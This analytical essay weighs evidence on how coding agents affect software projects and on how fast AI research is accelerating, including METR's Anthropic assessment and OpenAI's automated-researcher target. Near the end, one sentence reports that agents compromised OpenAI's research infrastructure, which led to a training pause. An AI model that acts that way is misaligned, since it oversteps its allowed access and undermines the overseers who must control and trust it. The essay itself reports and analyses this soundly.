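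Other measures suggest that firms are not moving from buying software to building it. Among 13,338 developers who build software for their own organization, only 18.6% said they were replacing a paid supplier. Most were writing small scripts or tools for their team. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while the share that firms built themselves fell slightly. But the national accounts value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so its measured value would not rise if the same staff built twice as much.

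Malo and colleagues could not link any particular in-house tool to a verified cancelled purchase. The McKinsey respondents might have skipped a $50 subscription or a $5 million system, and nobody checked whether the replacements worked. The 32% is therefore evidence that agents influence some purchasing decisions, but it doesn't show that customers are abandoning suppliers.

Building also makes the customer responsible for testing, security, moving the data and later repairs. One group of developers used agents to produce 12 alternatives to programs such as Photoshop and Excel in 12 days, but the group rated the typical one only 50% ready for real work. A company that builds software instead of buying a finished product takes on an extra development project, which can overrun or fail. If the company never makes a formal estimate, however, no overrun will appear in any record.

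### Why cancellations could rise while losses fall

Cancelling a project can be sensible. Suppose a company starts ten projects a year at $1 million each and cancels two halfway through. It loses $1 million, and its cancellation rate is 20%. With agents, it builds a $100,000 prototype for each of 20 ideas and cancels eight. Its cancellation rate doubles to 40%, but it loses only $800,000 and tries twice as many ideas.

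The recorded rate also depends on when the company starts counting an idea as a project. If it counts only the 12 that win approval after the prototype stage, it leaves out the eight dropped ideas and the rate could fall to zero. Overrun figures could improve for a similar reason. The best data on cost overruns exclude terminated projects, so a company that cancels its worst projects earlier will seem to overrun less.

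Cheap code helps much less when most of the money has gone on things other than code. When the British government abandoned its £1 billion benefits contract, the software was unfinished, but rewriting it cheaply would not have ended the contract or the arguments between the parties. Cheap code could also prolong a bad project, because a supplier can always offer another version next month. There seems to be no good evidence yet on whether organizations that use coding agents cancel more projects or cancel them sooner.

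### More small projects and a lower average failure rate

The average failure rate could also drop without any individual project becoming more likely to succeed. If 10% of small projects and 40% of large ones fail, the average drops when cheap code leads organizations to start many more small ones.

| Case | Small projects | Large projects | Failures | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
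| Before agents | 60, of which 6 fail | 40, of which 16 fail | 22 of 100 | 22% |
| Many more small projects | 360, of which 36 fail | 40, of which 16 fail | 52 of 400 | 13% |
| The same, but large projects get riskier | 360, of which 36 fail | 40, of which 20 fail | 56 of 400 | 14% |

In the second case, the average failure rate drops by nine percentage points, although projects of each size are as risky as before. In the third, half of the large projects fail, yet the average is still much lower than at the start. If a small project costs $100,000 and a large one $10 million, the money spent on failed projects rises from about $161 million to $164 million in the second case and $204 million in the third. Reporting failure rates by project size, or weighting them by cost, would avoid this mistake.

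Replacing a large project with small ones that are each useful on their own would be a real improvement. Cutting it into pieces that are all needed is not enough, because if a system needs ten parts and each has an independent 10% chance of failing, there is a 65% chance that at least one will fail.

### Procurement, old data, regulation and users

Large public projects often stall over work that involves little programming. Agents have sped up one part of procurement, reading the documents. XITASO's staff look through about 30 public tenders a day, and a complex one can contain 30 documents of 20 to 30 pages each. An AI tool cut the time to evaluate a tender from four hours to 30 minutes, although it does not show which passage each answer came from.

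This helps the bidder more than the government, and it could make overruns worse, because more companies will bid if bidding is cheap. In the earlier example of honest bids for a $1 million job, going from five bidders to ten would lower the average winning bid to about $540,000 and raise the overrun from about 54% to 86%. A government could avoid this by not automatically choosing the lowest bid, and it could use cheap prototypes to compare suppliers on what they can build.

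Agents should be good at parts of moving old data, such as writing the conversion programs and listing records that do not match. But if two benefit records give different birth dates for the same person, someone has to find out which is right. Old systems also have undocumented rules. At Itaú, such rules for exchanging data with existing systems were the most common cause of rework, even though the engineer had spent four years at the bank.

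Regulation also limits the gain. An agent can draft the paperwork for an approval, but the bank's features still had to wait for release windows and sign-offs. Some of XITASO's customers forbid AI or allow only certain tools. As the HealthCare.gov team found, developers cannot finish a system while the government is still writing the rules that the system must follow.

Agents may help most with user adoption, because staff can try the screens early and the team can fix complaints within days. Staff still need time to learn the system, and constant changes could make that harder. If 20,000 benefits officers each need two days of training, the training takes 40,000 working days, however quickly an agent wrote the code.

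## What this implies for forecasts of automated AI research

AI research involves a lot of programming, so agents that write code should speed it up too. Some of the gain from faster coding is lost before the software is finished, which is a good reason to expect research to speed up by much less than coding, but the speedup could still be large. METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, although outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind that estimate.

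### How forecasts turn coding into faster research

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional company whose AI models take over its coding and then its research. In December 2025 the same group released the AI Futures Model, which puts similar reasoning into equations. Both describe a loop:

1. Coding agents do more of the programming that research needs.
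2. Researchers can then run more experiments, as far as the company's computing power allows.
3. Someone decides which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them. Forecasters call this skill research taste.
4. The experiments lead to better training methods, which combine with growing computing power to produce a more capable model.
5. The new model codes better and has better research taste than the last one, and the loop starts again.

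AI research acceleration is the factor by which AI systems speed up progress in building better AI systems. If AI lets a company make a year's progress in six months, the acceleration is 2x.

The software evidence is most relevant to the second step, turning extra code into useful experiments. It is also relevant to the third, because people still have to decide what to build when coding gets faster. It doesn't help with the fourth, where the main question is how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

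AI 2027 already allows for a large loss at the second step, from faster coding to faster research. In the scenario's March 2027, the company runs enough copies of its model to equal 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times as fast. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because other parts of the work hold it back and extra coding becomes less valuable. Critics who point out that faster coding is not the same as faster research therefore agree with the scenario, and any disagreement on this point is about how large the loss is.

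### The argument for caution

The argument from software to research has four premises:

1. Coding agents increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software.
2. The gain shrinks because people still have to do much of the later work, such as review and integration.
3. AI research also involves a lot of work between writing code and getting a better model.
4. AI companies will find that work as hard to speed up as other companies do.

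Good evidence supports the first premise for ordinary companies up to early 2026. The second premise is likely true, since code reviews took longer after firms adopted agents, though other causes may have contributed.

The third is clearly true. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the steps of research at the company, which makes ChatGPT. Researchers design an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch faults during training, and add the ideas that work to a main training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up all the others.

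The fourth premise is the weakest, because AI companies differ from most software buyers in relevant ways. But even if all four premises hold, they imply only that research speeds up by less than coding, and coding at AI companies has sped up a lot. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, though it adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

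Using GitHub data to estimate how much Anthropic's eightfold rise in lines of code speeds up its research gives an answer that depends almost entirely on the measure. Demirer and colleagues found that releases on GitHub rose by about 30% while lines of code rose by about 1,630%. At that ratio, Anthropic's 700% rise in lines would speed up its research by only 13%. But commits on GitHub rose by about 180%, and if Anthropic's extra code is more like extra commits, the same method gives a speedup of 2.2x. A 13% speedup would hardly be worth discussing, while 2.2x is about as large as anyone has measured. The relationship between code and releases in ordinary software is too uncertain to settle how much AI research is speeding up.

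Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used economic models instead. He concluded that eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His estimate assumes that each line is as useful as a line written before 2025, which is doubtful because agents tend to write verbose code. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

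### Goals, customers and budgets at AI labs

AI labs often have goals they can measure. A researcher who wants a training program to run faster or a model to score higher on a test can find out within hours or days whether a change worked, while a team building a payroll system may wait weeks for a customer to say whether the team has understood the overtime rules. Most research code also has no outside customer. Its users work near the people who ordered it, and work can start without waiting for a government to pass a regulation.

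Agents at AI labs also help with work that comes after the coding. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, estimated how often agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them. In October, agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the latter as complex coding tasks.

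The argument for caution predicts almost the reverse. If agents were good at writing code and poor at everything after it, they should do worse at watching a training run than at programming. Some later steps in research may be easier to automate than the hardest coding. In the GitHub model, tools help most when they speed up the stages closest to release, so a lab could gain more from agents that look after experiments than from agents that write more code.

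OpenAI also reports that agents have reduced the need for coordination. Several of its teams used to hold office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took these problems to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Projects should finish sooner when fewer people have to wait for a colleague's help, even if nobody writes code faster.

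The speedup from an agent with a 46% success rate depends on how long it takes to instruct the agent, check its work and recover from its failures. Suppose a researcher gives an agent 100 tasks that would take three hours each, 300 hours in all, and spends 15 minutes per task on instructions and checks. The agent completes 46, and the researcher does the other 54 from scratch. This takes 187 hours, a speedup of 1.6x. If it takes another hour to discover each failure, the speedup falls to 1.24x. If each failed attempt instead leaves half the work done, the speedup is 2.8x. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so these speedups don't describe their whole job.

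OpenAI's researchers also use AI much more heavily than the ordinary firms in the field studies, so those studies' results may not carry over to them. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Over a month of 21 working days, that is about $50,000, nearly seven times what Ramp found at the businesses that use AI most heavily, though OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price for its own models. Heavy spending is not itself evidence of faster research, since JetBrains engineers made few extra commits in the weeks when they used many more tokens.

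### Computing power and judgment

An experiment in AI research often means training a model, which can occupy many expensive chips for days. If an agent writes the code in ten minutes instead of a day, the training still takes as long. Researchers who prepare experiments faster will eventually have to wait for chips, much as pull requests wait for reviewers.

OpenAI has some evidence of such a queue. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips assigned to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity almost immediately, which suggests that researchers had many other experiments ready and were short of chips rather than code. The number of experiments per researcher had also reached its highest level since records began in January 2025. But OpenAI had bought much more computing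 power over the same period, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

However, agents can loosen this limit, because better code and closer monitoring can help researchers learn more from the same chips. An agent that finds a serious bug before a week-long training run saves a week of chip time, and one that notices on the first day that the run is failing saves most of that week. Agents can also test an idea on a small model before researchers use a lot of computing power on it.

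Judgment is harder to measure. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. High-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of the text its agents write, but that is weak evidence by itself, because a good plan may be one paragraph while the code to carry it out runs to thousands of lines. How often people have to intervene is better evidence. In the six months before September, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

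OpenAI expects that the hardest tasks to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. Ordinary software projects show the same pattern, which could limit the gains before AI can do research by itself.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how these forces balance is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment for eleven weeks. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but didn't pay it.

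The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. The index combines many tests of AI models into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast it rose afterward.

| Estimate | Rate of progress relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |
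| Anthropic's index | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without it would be 1.2. AI research acceleration would then be 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7x. If the true current rate is 1.4 and the same 80% applies, the acceleration would be 1.3x. Both are large compared with the gains in the field studies of software, where finished output rose by at most about 12% in one and 30% in the other.

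METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It also reports that AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. If METR is right about both, AI can speed up research a great deal while people still make the main decisions.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public can see the index but not METR's main reasons for crediting AI with so much of the change. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and Bot Mutiny reports that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

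Anthropic's numbers give some support. In a public report in August, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in a private version of the report was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

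### Other explanations for Anthropic's faster progress

Anthropic may have been late to a technique that other companies already used. In a comment on the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so their doubled pace of improvement could be the same one-off gain a year later.

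Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports part of this account. The best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, and the change came around the time reasoning models appeared. A late catch-up would also help to explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4x when it includes every developer. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and it attributes only the current rate mostly to AI. The disagreement is therefore mostly about 2026, and most of the evidence that could settle it is redacted.

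METR's data are also consistent with more than one pattern of growth. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that they fit a jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump from one unusually good model would be real progress, but it might not happen again.

The acceleration remains under both alternatives, but they make 1.3x or 1.5x about as believable as 2x. They also matter a great deal to anyone extending the trend into 2027.

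Higher scores also may not mean equally large gains in ordinary work. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, though two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's index. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it much better than an earlier model at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

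### A trial on one fixed research task

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a more direct test. METR randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data) run as fast as possible. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8x.

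The pilot compares two AI models with each other, so it doesn't show how fast people work with either one compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.9 times their normal speed, Fable 5 would make them only about 1.6 times as fast.

This design avoids a problem with the second developer trial, which METR thought was probably missing the most active AI users. Everyone in the pilot gets an AI model, so heavy users have less reason to stay away, and the task is fixed, so people can't choose work that suits AI.

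A 1.8x gain from a newer model is big, but making a program run faster is close to the best case for an agent, because each attempt yields a measurement of whether it worked. Nobody had to decide whether the program was worth speeding up. The pilot also counted only active human time, which excludes any time spent waiting for chips.

### How much faster researchers must be working

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's result that if progress has doubled, AI must have multiplied researchers' labour by much more than two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

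AI progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For total progress to double to four units a year while computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods used to contribute two of every three units, they must improve 2.5 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x, partly because some of the acceleration may not be due to AI.

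Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes a standard economic formula, which can be written as

speed of finding better methods = labour^w × experiment computing^(1−w)

where w is the weight on labour. She gives the two equal weight, so w is 0.5. With the same computing power, labour then has to grow fourfold to double the speed and ninefold to triple it. Because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, she puts the current figure at about 10x, with a lot of uncertainty.

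The answer is sensitive to the weight, which nobody knows well.

| Weight on labour | Labour needed to double the speed | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10x | 39x |
| 0.5 | 4x | 9x |
| 0.7 | 2.7x | 4.8x |

Cotra points out that 10x is close to the 12x that Anthropic staff report informally. That agreement is not very reassuring, because the developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged how AI affected their own speed.

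A tenfold gain of this kind means that each researcher does ten days of work in one, including the thinking and the meetings, which is worth more than having ten times as many staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this serial labour acceleration, and its author thought even a fourfold gain from an earlier model very unlikely. METR's assessment makes a gain of that size easier to believe, though a forecast that assumed a smaller acceleration or gave labour more weight would require a much smaller gain.

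Cotra also reaches the opposite conclusion from the argument for caution, while agreeing that most of the gain in labour does not carry over to progress. Cotra argues that the gain in labour is so big, at 10x, that the resulting 2x gain in progress is still large.

The formula could overestimate the speedup, because it lets extra labour make up for scarce chips without limit. In the GitHub model, extra code is a much worse substitute for a project's other needs. If labour and computing power were equally important in a model of that type, even unlimited labour would make the search for better methods only 1.26 times as fast. If METR is right that progress doubled and that AI was the main cause, computing power cannot yet be such a hard limit, unless Anthropic's computing power for experiments grew faster than before. That could have happened even if its computing power for training grew steadily.

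### Rapid acceleration or human limits

If faster AI progress speeds up AI research further, the next year could differ greatly from the last. Cotra argues that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz puts current progress several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

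Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) take a different position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence, and they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organizations than on what AI can do. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

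Much of this does not directly contradict forecasts of automated AI research. Anthropic could double the speed of its research while a benefits agency still takes three years to replace its computer system, because the agency has to clean up its records, train its staff and wait for new rules. The four field studies are quite consistent with this. They are evidence about how quickly other organizations can use AI, but only weak evidence about how quickly an AI lab can improve it.

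The two sides do disagree about open-ended work inside the labs. If AI can learn research taste from enough checkable examples, the decisions still left to humans will not slow research for long. If learning it requires slow feedback from a few expensive experiments, as choosing a direction for next year's model probably does, AI could keep improving at well-specified tasks while the most important decisions take as long as ever. METR's result doesn't settle this because it covers well-specified tasks. The extrapolations to 2027 seem too confident because they extend about a year of disputed data into a period when the remaining work will be the hardest for AI. But the claim that human limits will keep acceleration small already looks doubtful at Anthropic.

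### OpenAI's March 2028 target as a schedule

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a large software project with a deadline set by the people doing the work, and such deadlines usually slip. When OpenAI restated the target in September 2026, about 18 months remained. The typical public-sector project that Budzier and Flyvbjerg studied took 24% longer than planned. The same overrun on those 18 months would move the date to July 2028.

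Government IT projects are a poor reference class for OpenAI's target, and there isn't a good one, because nobody has built an automated researcher before. Schedules are generally less reliable for new kinds of project. OpenAI's planners may have counted on further speedups from AI, in which case the target has the same weakness as a budget that assumes a 3x gain in coding. A company competing for staff and investors also has reasons to announce an early date.

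However, OpenAI has met one such deadline. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and by its own measurements it succeeded. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were completing fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Both can be true because the definition allows human direction and sets no required success rate. But a loose definition also makes a deadline easier to meet. For the March 2028 goal, it will matter a lot whether "automated researcher" means a system that sometimes finishes a project or one that a lab could rely on.

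Several outside predictions have recently been too slow. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team did not expect substantial acceleration. The AI Futures Model, when it came out, gave later dates for automated coding than AI 2027 had. The planning fallacy could still apply to AI, because it concerns people's predictions about their own work. In the 1994 research with the thesis students, Roger Buehler and colleagues also found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. OpenAI's target could therefore be too early even though outsiders have been too cautious.

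The slow predictions were also about how fast progress would be at a particular time, while the March 2028 target is about when a complete system will work. Even if progress is twice as fast as expected, the system can still arrive late if the last parts turn out to be much harder than the first. Software projects often go this way, with most features finished early and integration taking up the final months.

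The companies may also slow down on purpose. In July, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). If OpenAI misses its target because it paused for safety, that would be a schedule overrun, but not evidence that AI could not have done the research.
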